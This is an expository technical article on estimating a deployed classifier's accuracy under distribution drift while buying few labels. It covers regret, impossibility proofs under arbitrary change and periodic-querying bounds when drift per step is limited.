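# Monitoring a deployed model's accuracy under distribution drift: the problem, regret in terms of drift size, and why a drift assumption is needed

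## The monitoring problem: a fixed model, changing data and costly labels

Accuracy monitoring is the task of estimating how often a machine-learning model is right after deployment. Engineers measure accuracy before release on labelled examples held back from training. After release, the incoming data gradually stop resembling the training data, so that measurement goes out of date. The new data also arrive without labels, so repeating the measurement means paying someone to label them. The research problem is how precisely one can estimate the model's current accuracy while paying for as few labels as possible.

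*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) poses this problem mathematically and illustrates it with a social media platform. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) decides whether a post should lead to a ban, and the platform wants to notice when the classifier gets worse. A human moderator can check whether the classifier got any given post right, but this review is expensive, so the platform has to choose which posts the moderator sees.

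When a deployed model's accuracy falls, nothing obvious happens. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study based on seven focus groups, reports that such systems "fail silently", making wrong decisions without crashing. A moderation classifier that has lost ten points of accuracy still returns an answer for every post, at the usual speed.

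### The stream and the ways it can shift

Time runs in steps t = 1, ..., T, one per post, where T is the length of the deployment. At step t a post X_t arrives, together with a correct answer Y_t (1 for a ban, 0 for no ban) that the platform does not see. The pair is a random draw from a probability distribution P_t, which may differ from one step to the next. The sequence of inputs is the stream. The model f stays the same throughout, and its current accuracy is

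µ_t = Pr[f(X_t) = Y_t],

the probability that the prediction is correct on an input drawn from the distribution in force at step t.

The platform cannot observe µ_t directly, but it can make a label query, in which it pays an expert for Y_t and learns whether the classifier was right on that one post. Ginart and colleagues contrast this with signal processing, where measurements tend to be exact. The result of a label query is more like one toss of a coin whose bias is µ_t. If the accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 35 labels, the batch size in their experiments, has a standard error of about five percentage points.

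The distribution can change in three basic ways. In covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, as when new slang spreads through the platform but the rule for what deserves a ban stays the same. In label shift, class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, as when abusive posts become more common during an election but read the same as before. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and answers changes, as when the platform rewrites its policy and posts that were fine last week now deserve a ban.

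Any of the three may or may not hurt accuracy. Suppose the classifier is right on 98% of acceptable posts and 80% of abusive ones. If the abusive share rises from 5% to 25%, accuracy falls from 97.1% to 93.5%, even though the classifier treats each kind of post as before. If it had been equally accurate on both kinds, the same shift would not have changed its overall accuracy. Concept drift is especially hard to detect without labels, because the posts themselves can look the same before and after. Ginart and colleagues conclude that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy.

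### How practitioners monitor, with labels and without

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 studies, 100 from the academic literature and 36 from grey literature such as preprints, company websites and tool documentation. With labels, the usual method is the obvious one: compare predictions with true answers and track accuracy, precision, recall or squared error. Without labels, engineers use substitutes. Some track the model's own confidence in its predictions. Others run a second model trained for the same task and look for disagreements, or train a further model to predict the first one's errors. Many compare recent inputs or predictions with older ones, using statistical tests or measures of distance between distributions, and treat a large difference as a sign of trouble. (Terms are loose in this literature. The review uses "label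 drift" in one place for a change in the model's predictions and in another for a change in the true labels.)

Nearly half of the studies need no true labels (52% of the academic studies and 36% of the grey literature), and another 42% of the grey literature needs labels for only part of the data. But only two of the 136 studies state monitoring with limited labels as their goal. That count probably understates the research, since the review excluded large language models and papers that present only a drift-detection method. Still, it suggests that most work either assumes labels are available or does without them, and that few people consider how many labels are worth buying.

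*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that a monitor that uses no labels can guarantee a limit on its false alarms only under assumptions about the model's calibration, meaning how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that drift in a model's predictions can be seen without labels but does not by itself establish that performance is worse. Their review also found little field evidence on monitoring tools in general. Of 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production.

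There is little evidence on how common monitoring is. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Seventy per cent had met problems in deployed systems, including declining model performance, and many still monitored by hand. The paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most production models had no monitoring. The 2025 survey recruited its participants mostly through direct messages on LinkedIn and partly from a paid panel, and 35% of them lived in Pakistan, so its percentages are a rough guide at best.

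### The monitoring game

*MLDemon* assigns a cost to each label and lets the monitor choose when to request one. The monitor starts with µ_0, the accuracy that the engineers measured on held-out data. Each step then runs as follows.

1. A post X_t arrives and the classifier makes its prediction.
2. The monitor decides whether to buy the label, a_t = 1, or not, a_t = 0.
3. If it buys, it learns whether the prediction was right.
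4. It states an estimate µ̂_t of the current accuracy.

The monitor may use all the data it has received so far, including unlabeled posts. It cannot use future data or go back to buy the label of an old post. The query rate, Q = (1/T) Σ a_t, is the fraction of steps at which it buys a label.

What counts as a good estimate depends on what the platform wants to do with it. In the estimation problem the platform wants the number itself, and the monitoring risk is the mean absolute error:

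R_mae = (1/T) Σ |µ̂_t − µ_t|.

In the decision problem the platform only wants to know whether accuracy is above or below a threshold ρ. Let W_t equal 1 if µ̂_t and µ_t lie on opposite sides of ρ, and 0 otherwise. There are then two natural risks, one binary and one called the hinge risk:

R_bin = (1/T) Σ W_t

R_hinge = (1/T) Σ |ρ − µ_t| W_t.

The binary risk counts wrong verdicts, while the hinge risk weights each one by how far the true accuracy µ_t is from the threshold ρ. With ρ = 0.85, missing a fall to 0.84 adds 0.01 to the hinge sum and missing a fall to 0.60 adds 0.25, but either miss adds 1 to the binary sum. R_hinge cannot exceed R_mae, because an estimate on the wrong side of ρ is at least as far from µ_t as ρ is. Any guarantee on the absolute error therefore also applies to the hinge risk.

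The combined loss adds the cost of labels:

L = cQ + R,

where c, a number between 0 and 1, is the price of a label in units of monitoring error. At c = 0.1, labelling every post is as bad as being wrong by ten percentage points at every step. Both terms are amortised, that is, divided by the length of the deployment, so one-off costs fade: a thousand labels bought at launch hardly register over ten million posts.

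Instead of setting a price per label, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) fixes a budget of labels in advance and minimises the mean squared error of the estimate. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) also works under a budget, but evaluates a monitor by how quickly it raises an alarm after a change. The advantage of a price per label is that a single number can rank a less accurate monitor that uses few labels against a more accurate one that uses many.

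### A stream of ten steps

In an invented example, accuracy holds at 0.90 for four steps and then falls by 0.02 per step. The platform wants a warning when accuracy is below ρ = 0.85, and c = 0.1. The monitor starts with an accuracy estimate of 0.90 and buys labels at steps 4 and 8. Its crude rule is to subtract 0.10 from the estimate after a mistake and otherwise leave it unchanged. The first label shows a correct prediction and the second shows a mistake.

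| Step | µ_t | Label | µ̂_t | Absolute error | Wrong side of 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 0.90 | right | 0.90 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 0.88 | – | 0.90 | 0.02 | no |
| 6 | 0.86 | – | 0.90 | 0.04 | no |
| 7 | 0.84 | – | 0.90 | 0.06 | yes |
| 8 | 0.82 | mistake | 0.80 | 0.02 | no |
| 9 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0 | no |
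| 10 | 0.78 | – | 0.80 | 0.02 | no |

The absolute errors sum to 0.16, so R_mae = 0.016. Two labels in ten steps give Q = 0.2, and the combined loss is L = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.016 = 0.036. In the decision problem, the only wrong verdict is at step 7. This gives R_bin = 0.1 and L = 0.12 with the binary loss, or R_hinge = 0.001 and L = 0.021 with the hinge loss.

A monitor that buys no labels and repeats 0.90 for ten steps has a loss of 0.042 under the absolute risk, so the two labels were worth their cost. Under the hinge risk, its loss is 0.016, lower than the 0.021 with the two labels, because the accuracy never fell far enough below the threshold to justify buying them.

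The monitor's result in the table also depended on luck. At step 8 the classifier still had an 82% chance of being right, in which case the estimate would have stayed at 0.90. Averaging over all four combinations of label outcomes gives an expected absolute risk of about 0.037 and an expected combined loss of about 0.057, which is higher than the loss from buying no labels. The theory is about this expected loss. The example also shows why single labels are a poor basis for an estimate. Periodic querying, the simplest serious method, buys a batch of labels on a fixed schedule and uses the batch average as the estimate until the next batch. A bigger batch gives a less noisy average but costs more, and the average becomes outdated between batches.

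### What regret means here

Regret here is the combined loss L minus the loss of an oracle that knows the current accuracy. The oracle buys no labels and makes no errors, so its loss is zero and regret equals L. Ginart and colleagues call L "regret" without defining the term.

Regret is usually defined differently in online learning, where a learner chooses an action at every step and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action, chosen in hindsight and kept throughout. The equivalent for a monitor would be a comparison with the best constant estimate for the whole deployment, which is a weak benchmark when accuracy moves. On the ten-step stream, the best constant is any number from 0.86 to 0.88, with a mean absolute error of 0.038. The run in the table, with L = 0.036, has a regret of −0.002 against this constant, even though the monitor missed the fall below the threshold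 at step 7. Its regret against the oracle is 0.036.

Online learning usually reports total regret, and a good learner's total grows more slowly than T, so its average regret tends to zero. Monitoring regret is already an average, and it need not tend to zero as the deployment gets longer. If the data keep drifting, old labels keep losing their value, and the monitor has to keep buying new ones or accept a larger error. The lowest achievable average depends on how fast the data drift.

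### Total variation distance and the drift bound

To speak of speed one needs a distance between distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

d_TV(P, P′) = sup_A |P(A) − P′(A)|,

where A ranges over all events and "sup" (supremum) means, roughly, the largest value. Suppose a post has only two possible outcomes, abusive or acceptable, and the abusive share was 10% yesterday and is 13% today. The event "abusive" differs by 0.03 and so does the event "acceptable". The event "one or the other" has probability 1 on both days, and "neither" has probability 0. The distance is therefore 0.03.

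The distributions P_t cover whole posts and their correct answers, and one of their many events is "the classifier is right". Accuracy is the probability of that event, so it cannot change by more than the total variation distance, as Ginart and colleagues prove in two lines. However, a large distance does not imply a large change in accuracy. If every user switched from English to Spanish overnight, the distance would be 1, but a classifier equally good in both languages would keep its accuracy.

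The drift bound assumes that the total variation distance between the distributions of consecutive steps never exceeds a fixed number Δ. On the ten-step stream, Δ would have to be at least 0.02, since the accuracy falls by that much in one step. Ginart and colleagues need an assumption of this kind because no labelling strategy can have a guarantee under arbitrary change. They defend this one on the grounds that many systems handle hundreds or thousands of queries an hour, while many real drifts take days or weeks. This is plausible for slang, but less so for a policy change that takes effect at noon and alters the correct answer for every affected post in a single step.

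### What the formulation leaves out

This setup assumes that the expert answers instantly. Real moderators have queues, so their labels arrive late. A label that arrives d steps late is evidence of the deployed model's accuracy d steps ago, which can differ from its current accuracy by up to dΔ under the drift bound.

The expert is also assumed to be always right. If moderators misjudge 5% of posts at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% will agree with them only 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). Buying more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this 4-point error.

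The model also stays fixed until it is retired at step T. In practice, an alarm may well lead to retraining or replacement, and the labels bought for monitoring could serve as training data. A moderator who checks a post can also reverse a wrongful ban immediately. L counts neither benefit, so it probably undervalues labels. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge all of these gaps and leave them to future work.

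µ_t has further limitations. It gives a wrongful ban and a missed threat the same weight, and it can hold steady while accuracy falls sharply for users of one language and improves for everyone else. It also assumes that each prediction is either right or wrong. That suits a ban decision but is harder to apply to systems that write open-ended text, where judging correctness may itself require semantic or human evaluation, as Naveed and colleagues note in their 2026 review.

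## Why no monitor can be guaranteed to work under arbitrary change

Ginart and colleagues claim without proof that no labelling strategy can guarantee reasonable performance under arbitrary change. The claim is true, and it has short proofs for a monitor with no labels, with some labels and with a label at every step. The proofs given here come from no published source, but they mostly use the standard method of constructing two worlds in which the monitor receives the same data but the model's accuracy differs. The monitor has to behave the same way in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one.

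A monitor can ignore the data, request no labels and always estimate µ_t as 1/2. Because µ_t lies between 0 and 1, this estimate is never off by more than 1/2, so the monitor's combined loss is at most 1/2 however µ_t changes. A guarantee for any other monitor is therefore reasonable only if it bounds the combined loss below 1/2.

### No labels

Suppose the posts have the same distribution at every step. In one world the classifier's answer is always correct, so µ_t = 1. In the other it is always wrong, so µ_t = 0. Without labels, the monitor sees the same posts and predictions in both worlds, so its estimates are the same too. An estimate µ̂_t is off by 1 − µ̂_t in the first world and by µ̂_t in the second. These errors add up to 1 at every step, so the monitoring risk is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. No monitor without labels can therefore guarantee a lower risk than one that always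 estimates 1/2. Knowing µ_0, the accuracy before release, doesn't help, because the change may come at the first step.

The argument also works when the classifier is wrong about only some posts. If two accuracies that differ by d are both compatible with the same inputs, any estimate is off by at least d/2 in one of the two cases. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of posts, and a new policy reverses the correct answer for a category that makes up 30% of posts and that the classifier had always got right. Accuracy falls to 60%, but the posts look the same as before. A monitor without labels can report 75% and be off by 15 points whether or not the policy changed, or report another number and risk a larger error. A monitor that buys labels only when the inputs change would never buy one here.

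### Which shifts can be handled without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows what a label-free method must assume. The analysis allows unlimited data, so the method knows exactly the source distribution p_s(x, y), from which the labelled examples came, and the distribution p_t(x) of the new inputs. It lacks only p_t(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input in the new data. Proposition 1 states that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with p_s(x, y) and p_t(x), leave a single possible p_t(y|x).

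One direction is immediate, since anyone who knows p_t(x) and p_t(y|x) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. For the other, suppose two versions of p_t(y|x) are both possible. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever answer 1 is more likely under the first version than under the second, and answers 1 wherever answer 1 is less likely under the first. Its error is strictly higher under the first version, and there is no way to tell from the available data which version is true.

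The proof picks a classifier for which monitoring fails, but a platform monitors one particular classifier, whose accuracy can be identifiable even when p_t(y|x) is not. For example, suppose a model with three classes labels a post as spam when the post is really either abusive or harmless. The model is wrong in both cases, so measuring its accuracy doesn't require knowing which is true. The proposition therefore rules out a method that works for every classifier, but it doesn't show that monitoring must fail in a particular deployment.

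Covariate shift and label shift both satisfy the condition. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) does not change, so the source data already contain it, provided that every kind of new input also occurred in the source. One can then measure accuracy on the labelled source examples, weighted by p_t(x)/p_s(x). Under label shift, the weights are p_t(y)/p_s(y), and one can work out the new class frequencies from the new inputs if the input distributions of the classes are linearly independent.

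The two recipes can give very different answers from the same data. In a made-up example, a classifier bans every post that contains a phrase from a fixed list. Before release, 10% of posts are abusive. The listed phrases occur in 90% of abusive posts and 10% of acceptable ones, so 18% of all posts contain one, and half of those are abusive. The classifier is right 90% of the time. After release, the share of posts with a listed phrase rises to 50%.

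| Assumed shift | What happened | Current accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift | Abusive posts rose from 10% to 50% of the total | 90% |
| Covariate shift | The phrases became popular with everyone, and half of the posts containing them are still abusive | 74% |

The unlabelled posts are consistent with both assumptions about the shift. Garg and colleagues' Corollary 1 is the general result that, with no assumptions about the classifier, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They illustrate this with two bell-shaped classes whose proportions change, and claim that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong because of a wrong sign in the derivation. If the classes start out equally common, a classifier that cuts midway between them has the same error under both assumptions. The corollary still holds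 because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ, and a classifier that always predicts the same class is enough.

Label-free estimates can still be useful. The same paper proposes one, Average Thresholded Confidence. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source examples below it equals the model's error rate on that data. It then estimates the error on new data as the share of examples below the same threshold. In the paper's benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But the estimate depends only on the inputs and the model, so it would not change after the policy change described above. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail on some shifts.

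*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from accuracy to prediction sets, in which a classifier returns several plausible labels when it is unsure. The goal is to cover each class, meaning that the set should include it at least, say, 90% of the time when it is the correct one. The paper allows unrestricted joint shift, so the inputs and the relation between inputs and answers may both change in any way. It then compares two worlds with the same labelled source data and the same new inputs. In one world, a group of inputs belongs entirely to class c, although the model's scores make c look implausible there, while in the other, none of the group belongs to c.

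A rule without labels has to cover c in both worlds, so it must often include c for this group, and in the second world those inclusions are wasted. Han and colleagues calculate the waste as m(θ − α)/θ extra labels per input, where m is the group's share of inputs, θ is the share of class c that falls in the group in the first world, and α is the permitted miss rate. With m = 0.2, θ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the waste is 0.16 extra labels per input. Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't reduce it. A rule can always return every label, which is valid but uninformative, just as a monitor can always report that accuracy is between 0 and 100%.

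Experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that such failures also occur outside constructed examples. They used source labels to set a threshold for each class of an action-recognition model, with a target of 90% coverage. Coverage was 93% on a new camera view within the same dataset. On a different dataset recorded with another sensor, it was 49% overall and close to zero for the weakest class. The source thresholds gave no way to predict which would happen. Han and colleagues add that the failure on the second dataset doesn't show what kind of shift caused it.

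### Some labels

Now suppose the monitor can buy labels. Before each step, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, every correct answer at that step agrees with the classifier, so µ_t = 1, and if it lands tails, every correct answer is the opposite of the classifier's, so µ_t = 0. The distribution of posts stays the same throughout.

The monitor has to decide whether to buy before it knows the toss, and neither the post nor any earlier label carries information about it. If it doesn't buy, its error is µ̂_t or 1 − µ̂_t with equal probability. The average is exactly 1/2, whatever it states. If it does buy, the label reveals µ_t and the error can be zero. With Q as the expected query rate, the expected combined loss therefore satisfies

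L ≥ cQ + (1 − Q)/2.

This bound does not depend on the length of the deployment. At c = 0.1, a monitor that labels one post in ten has a loss of at least 0.01 + 0.45 = 0.46, even after ten million posts. That is barely better than the 0.5 of the monitor that ignores the data. In an opinion poll, a thousand answers can describe a whole population because the people asked resemble the people not asked. On this stream, a label removes the error only at the step where the monitor requested it.

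A fixed sequence can replace the random coin tosses. The bound is an average over all possible sequences of tosses, so for any given monitor, some fixed sequence is at least as bad as the average. An adversary who knew the monitor's strategy could write that sequence down in advance, leaving only the draw of posts and any randomness in the monitor itself.

### A label at every step

No labeling budget is large enough to solve the problem, even though a monitor that labels everything makes no errors on the coin-toss stream. A comparison with a second stream shows why. On that stream, µ_t = 1/2 at every step because each correct answer is itself a fair coin toss unrelated to the post.

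A monitor that buys every label sees the same thing on both streams: a run of "right" and "wrong" outcomes that are independent and equally likely. Its estimates therefore have the same distribution on both. On the coin-toss stream µ_t is always at a distance of 1/2 from 1/2, so

|µ̂_t − 1/2| + |µ̂_t − µ_t| ≥ 1/2.

The expected value of the first term is the monitor's error on the steady stream, and the expected value of the second is its error on the coin-toss stream. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. The inequality holds at steps with or without a label, so no monitor can guarantee a loss below 1/4 at any query rate, even if it queries a label at every step.

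A monitor can reach that figure by buying every label and estimating 3/4 after a right prediction and 1/4 after a wrong one. Its expected error is then at most 1/4 for any value of µ_t. Because this monitor uses only the current label, a complete history cannot improve the best possible guarantee under arbitrary change. Buying every label instead of none lowers the guaranteed error from 0.5 to 0.25, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.25.

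The steady stream does not drift at all. On the coin-toss stream, the total variation distance between consecutive steps is 1, the maximum, whenever the coin changes sides. Since the labels look the same on both, even a full record of them isn't enough to tell whether a stream is stable or repeatedly changing by the maximum amount. Measuring the drift first and then choosing a monitoring strategy to suit it is therefore impossible without already assuming something about the drift.

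Smaller swings in accuracy cause a smaller version of the same problem. A classifier with a constant accuracy of 0.9 produces outcomes with the same distribution as one whose accuracy is set to 0.8 or 1.0 by a fresh fair coin toss at each step, so any monitor is off by at least 0.05 on average in one of these cases. The problem also affects warnings that accuracy is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is ρ = 0.85, and one classifier has a constant accuracy of 0.80 while another is perfect on a random 80% of steps and always wrong on the rest. After a right prediction, the correct verdict is "below" for the first and "above" for the second. Both are right on 80% of steps, so a monitor that must give one of the two verdicts is wrong on at least 40% of steps for one of them.

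Each distribution yields only one observation, so there is nothing to average. Han and colleagues show how much repeated observations help for prediction sets. With labels from the new distribution, the number needed per class grows only as log K/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the tolerated error in the thresholds. In one experiment with 60 classes, 74 labels per class were enough for their audit to set a finite threshold for every class. But those labels all came from one fixed distribution. On a stream, a monitor can average yesterday's labels with today's only to the extent that the two days' distributions are similar.

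### Learning a new classifier is a different problem

Older impossibility results concern domain adaptation, in which a learner must use labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution to produce a classifier that works on the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that people had used to justify domain adaptation: that the two sets of inputs are similar, that some classifier available to the learner does well on both distributions, and that the shift is a covariate shift. Earlier work had shown that the first two together are sufficient. The paper proves that covariate shift can't replace either of them.

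One of its constructions places points on a line at small, equal intervals. The source uses only the odd-numbered points, all with answer 0. The target uses only the even-numbered points, with answers that are either all 1 or all 0. As the spacing shrinks, the source and target inputs become arbitrarily similar, as measured by the share of each that falls in any given interval. Covariate shift holds trivially in both cases, because no point occurs in both source and target. The learner can't distinguish the two possible targets, and any classifier's error rates on them add up to 1. So for every learner and any amount of data, there is a target on which, with probability at least 1/2, its classifier is wrong at least half of the time.

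This is the same device as in the proof for a monitor without labels, but monitoring can be easier than learning. A learner that could guarantee a classifier with an error of at most ε on the new data would also solve the monitoring problem. The platform could run that classifier beside the deployed model, and the rate at which the two disagreed would be within ε of the deployed model's true error. However, a deployed classifier that answers 1 on exactly half of the even-numbered points has an accuracy of 1/2 on those points under either set of answers, so a monitor can report that accuracy exactly even though no learner can guarantee a low error there. A theorem that rules out learning therefore doesn't rule out monitoring, and monitoring needs its own proofs.

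Ben-David and colleagues show that reweighting the source examples to match the new inputs can increase error. In their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and all the new ones fall in a narrow slice at the top. The source answers are 1 in that slice and 0 in a wider stretch just below it, so the best single cut-off for the source data answers 0 in the slice. If the answers in the slice are still 1, reweighting lowers the error on the new data from 1 to 0. If they have flipped to 0, reweighting raises the error from 0 to 1. The learner has the same data in both cases. A monitor that used reweighting to estimate the original cut-off's accuracy would therefore report 0 in both, although the true accuracy in the second case is 1.

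The other finding is that, even under covariate shift, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, despite adding strong assumptions about how source and target are related and assuming that a small class of classifiers contains a perfect one for the target. Most of the examples can be unlabelled, so the result is less bleak than it sounds. The result also explains why covariate shift is enough for Garg and colleagues, who assume that the input distributions are known exactly, but not for Ben-David and colleagues, who work with finite samples, in which the same long post will hardly ever appear twice.

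### What can escape the proofs

All three monitoring proofs are worst-case results about accuracy at each moment. They don't apply to a running average of accuracy over past steps, which a platform can estimate by buying labels at random, however the stream changes. They also don't show how well a monitor will do on a typical stream. For domain adaptation, *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) replaces the worst case with a probability distribution over the possible combinations of source, target and correct classifier. If a platform could assign a probability to each kind of change, it could likewise compute a best estimate and its expected error, although the reliability of the result would depend on how accurate those probabilities were.

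Restricting the kind of shift helps less on a stream than in Garg and colleagues' setting, where the method is given the whole current input distribution, because a monitor receives only one post per step. Suppose a classifier is always right on English posts and always wrong on Spanish ones. On one stream, each post is in English or Spanish with equal probability, so µ_t = 1/2. On another, a coin toss at each step decides whether the current distribution is all English or all Spanish, so µ_t is 1 or 0. This is pure covariate shift, and the language of each post shows whether the prediction was right, even without a label. The two streams still look identical to the monitor, so the bound of 1/4 still applies. To do better, the monitor needs many posts from the same distribution, or from distributions close to it.

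An assumption can also link old (source) and new (target) data without requiring them to be close. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes that some way of summarising the inputs makes the source and target classification tasks match, even if the raw inputs don't overlap at all. In its example, the inputs are points in a plane, and the two candidate summaries are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Sometimes the labelled source data already rule out the wrong coordinate. Sometimes unlabelled target points are needed to rule it out, which they do by lying far from all source points on that coordinate. If both coordinates fit equally well, only target labels can decide between them, but a few are enough. The paper is about learning, but it shows that the need for labels depends on what is assumed, not only on how far the data have moved.

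A drift bound alone does little for a monitor without labels. If accuracy can change by Δ per step, it can reach any value within 1/Δ steps, which is 10,000 posts at Δ = 0.0001. After that, the two worlds from the first proof are possible again. But the bound makes a recent label evidence about current accuracy. A fresh toss can move accuracy by at most Δ, for instance between 1/2 − Δ/2 and 1/2 + Δ/2, so the comparison with a steady stream forces an error of only Δ/4 instead of 1/4. Steady drift in one direction can cause a larger error, because many small changes add up before the monitor has enough labels to detect them.

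## The best achievable guarantee when drift per step is bounded

Under the drift bound, accuracy can't change faster than the distributions do:

|µ_t − µ_{t−1}| ≤ d_TV(P_t, P_{t−1}) ≤ Δ.

In k steps it moves by at most kΔ, so the monitor can average old labels as long as they are not too old.

Ginart and colleagues show that the best achievable combined loss under this assumption is of order Δ^(1/4). A simple buying schedule reaches this order, up to a logarithmic factor, and there is a family of streams on which no monitor can do better. Parts of the printed proofs need repair, but the result holds.

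As a running example, take Δ = 10⁻⁷. Accuracy can then change by one percentage point in 100,000 posts, which is about four days on a platform with 1,000 posts an hour.

### Periodic querying

Periodic querying requests labels for n consecutive steps, waits αn steps, and repeats. Each cycle lasts (1 + α)n steps, so the query rate is 1/(1 + α) regardless of the data. The estimate µ̂_t is the fraction of the n most recent labels that the model predicted correctly.

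Its error has two parts: sampling noise, and staleness, meaning how far accuracy has moved since the monitor bought the labels.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the noise. If X̄ is the average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, and E[X̄] is its expected value, then for any δ > 0

Pr(|X̄ − E[X̄]| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nδ²).

The outcomes don't need to have the same probability of being 1, so the inequality also holds on a drifting stream. But on such a stream E[X̄] is the average accuracy over the steps at which the monitor bought labels, and the monitor wants µ_t. Ginart and colleagues extend the inequality to cover the difference. A label from step i has an expected value of µ_i, which is within (t − i)Δ of µ_t. So E[X̄] is within

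ψ = (Δ/n) Σ (t − i)

of µ_t, where the sum runs over the n labels. In words, ψ is Δ times the average age of the labels. Adding the two errors gives

Pr(|X̄ − µ_t| ≥ δ + ψ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nδ²).

To keep the total within a tolerance ε, the proof reserves ε/3 for noise and 2ε/3 for staleness. With δ = ε/3, the right-hand side equals ε when the batch size is

n = 9 log(2/ε) / (2ε²),

where log is the natural logarithm. The length of the wait follows from

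α = ε³ / (15Δ log(2/ε)).

Multiplying the two gives a wait of αn = 0.3ε/Δ steps, during which accuracy can move by at most 0.3ε. The labels are oldest at the end of the wait, when their average age is αn plus about half a batch. That half batch adds about Δn/2 to the staleness, and to keep it small the proof assumes

Δ ≤ ε³ / (10 log(2/ε)).

Under this condition, Δn/2 is at most 0.225ε, and the total staleness stays below 2ε/3. At the fastest drift the condition allows, α is 2/3, so the monitor requests 60% of all labels. If the drift is faster, this method has no guarantee for tolerance ε.

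The estimate is now within ε of the current accuracy with probability at least 1 − ε at every step after the first batch. The query rate is below 1/α = 15Δ log(2/ε)/ε³. The denominator is cubed because halving the error requires batches that are four times as large, since noise falls with the square root of the number of labels, and twice as frequent. Together, these require eight times as many labels, plus a little more for the logarithm.

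For ε = 0.05, the condition allows any Δ up to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so it holds easily for Δ = 10⁻⁷. The formulas give about 6,640 labels per batch, α ≈ 22.6 and a wait of 150,000 steps, for a query rate of about 4.2%. On the platform with 1,000 posts an hour, moderators would check every post for almost seven hours and then none for just over six days.

A platform can also use the formulas in reverse, to find how much drift a given labeling rate can handle. If it can label one post in a hundred and wants ε = 0.05, then α = 99, and the schedule's guarantee holds for drift up to Δ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. For practical use, where Δ is usually unknown, Ginart and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the batch size and the wait, then calculating the ε and Δ that they support.

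### From a probability to an expected error

The monitoring risk is an expected error, but the guarantee so far bounds the probability that the error exceeds ε. That probability is at most ε, and the error is never more than 1, so the expected error is at most ε × 1 + ε = 2ε. The paper's appendix has ε instead of 2ε at this step.

This slip does no harm. A factor of two doesn't change the rate, and the stated value of ε turns out to be correct for another reason. The average of n labels has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), and its expected distance from its own mean cannot exceed its standard deviation. So at every step

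expected error ≤ 1/(2√n) + ψ.

With the batch size above, the first term is below 0.3ε and ψ is below 2ε/3, so their sum is less than ε. In the worked example, the sum is about 0.006 + 0.015 = 0.021, which is under the tolerance of 0.05.

Because of that slack, the schedule requests many more labels than necessary. If only expected error matters, the monitor can set n = 1/ε², which makes the first term ε/2, and wait until the staleness has also grown to ε/2. The query rate is then about 2Δ/ε³, with no logarithm. For ε = 0.05 and Δ = 10⁻⁷, the monitor queries 400 labels and then waits 249,800 steps, a query rate of 0.16%. That is about 26 times fewer labels for the same limit on expected error, but the schedule no longer guarantees that large errors are rare at any given step.

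Ginart and colleagues leave a logarithmic gap between their upper and lower bounds and say it would be interesting to close it. The standard-deviation argument closes it for periodic querying. The constants in their formulas come from a convenient proof and are not a good guide to how many labels a platform should buy. For the batches of 35 labels in the paper's experiments, the formula for n guarantees a tolerance of only about 0.44, hardly better than always answering 1/2, even though the standard deviation of the batch average is at most 0.085.

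The proof also depends on what the monitor does while it is buying a new batch. The paper's pseudocode averages the latest n labels, so each new label replaces the oldest one and the average age falls from the first purchase. The text, however, describes a monitor that keeps one batch's estimate for the whole period. If that monitor updates its estimate only when the next batch is complete, its labels are one batch older than the proof assumes. At the largest Δ the condition permits, staleness could then reach 0.975ε instead of staying below 2ε/3. Roughly halving that limit on Δ fixes this. In the worked example the difference is tiny, because accuracy can change by only 0.0007 during a batch.

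The paper mentions another option in a footnote, which is to buy labels one at a time at equal intervals. The monitor again averages the last n labels. Their average age is always about half of n intervals, whereas under the batch schedule it ranges from half a batch to almost a full cycle. Averaged over the deployment, this age is about the same under both schedules, but its maximum is about half as large with equal intervals.

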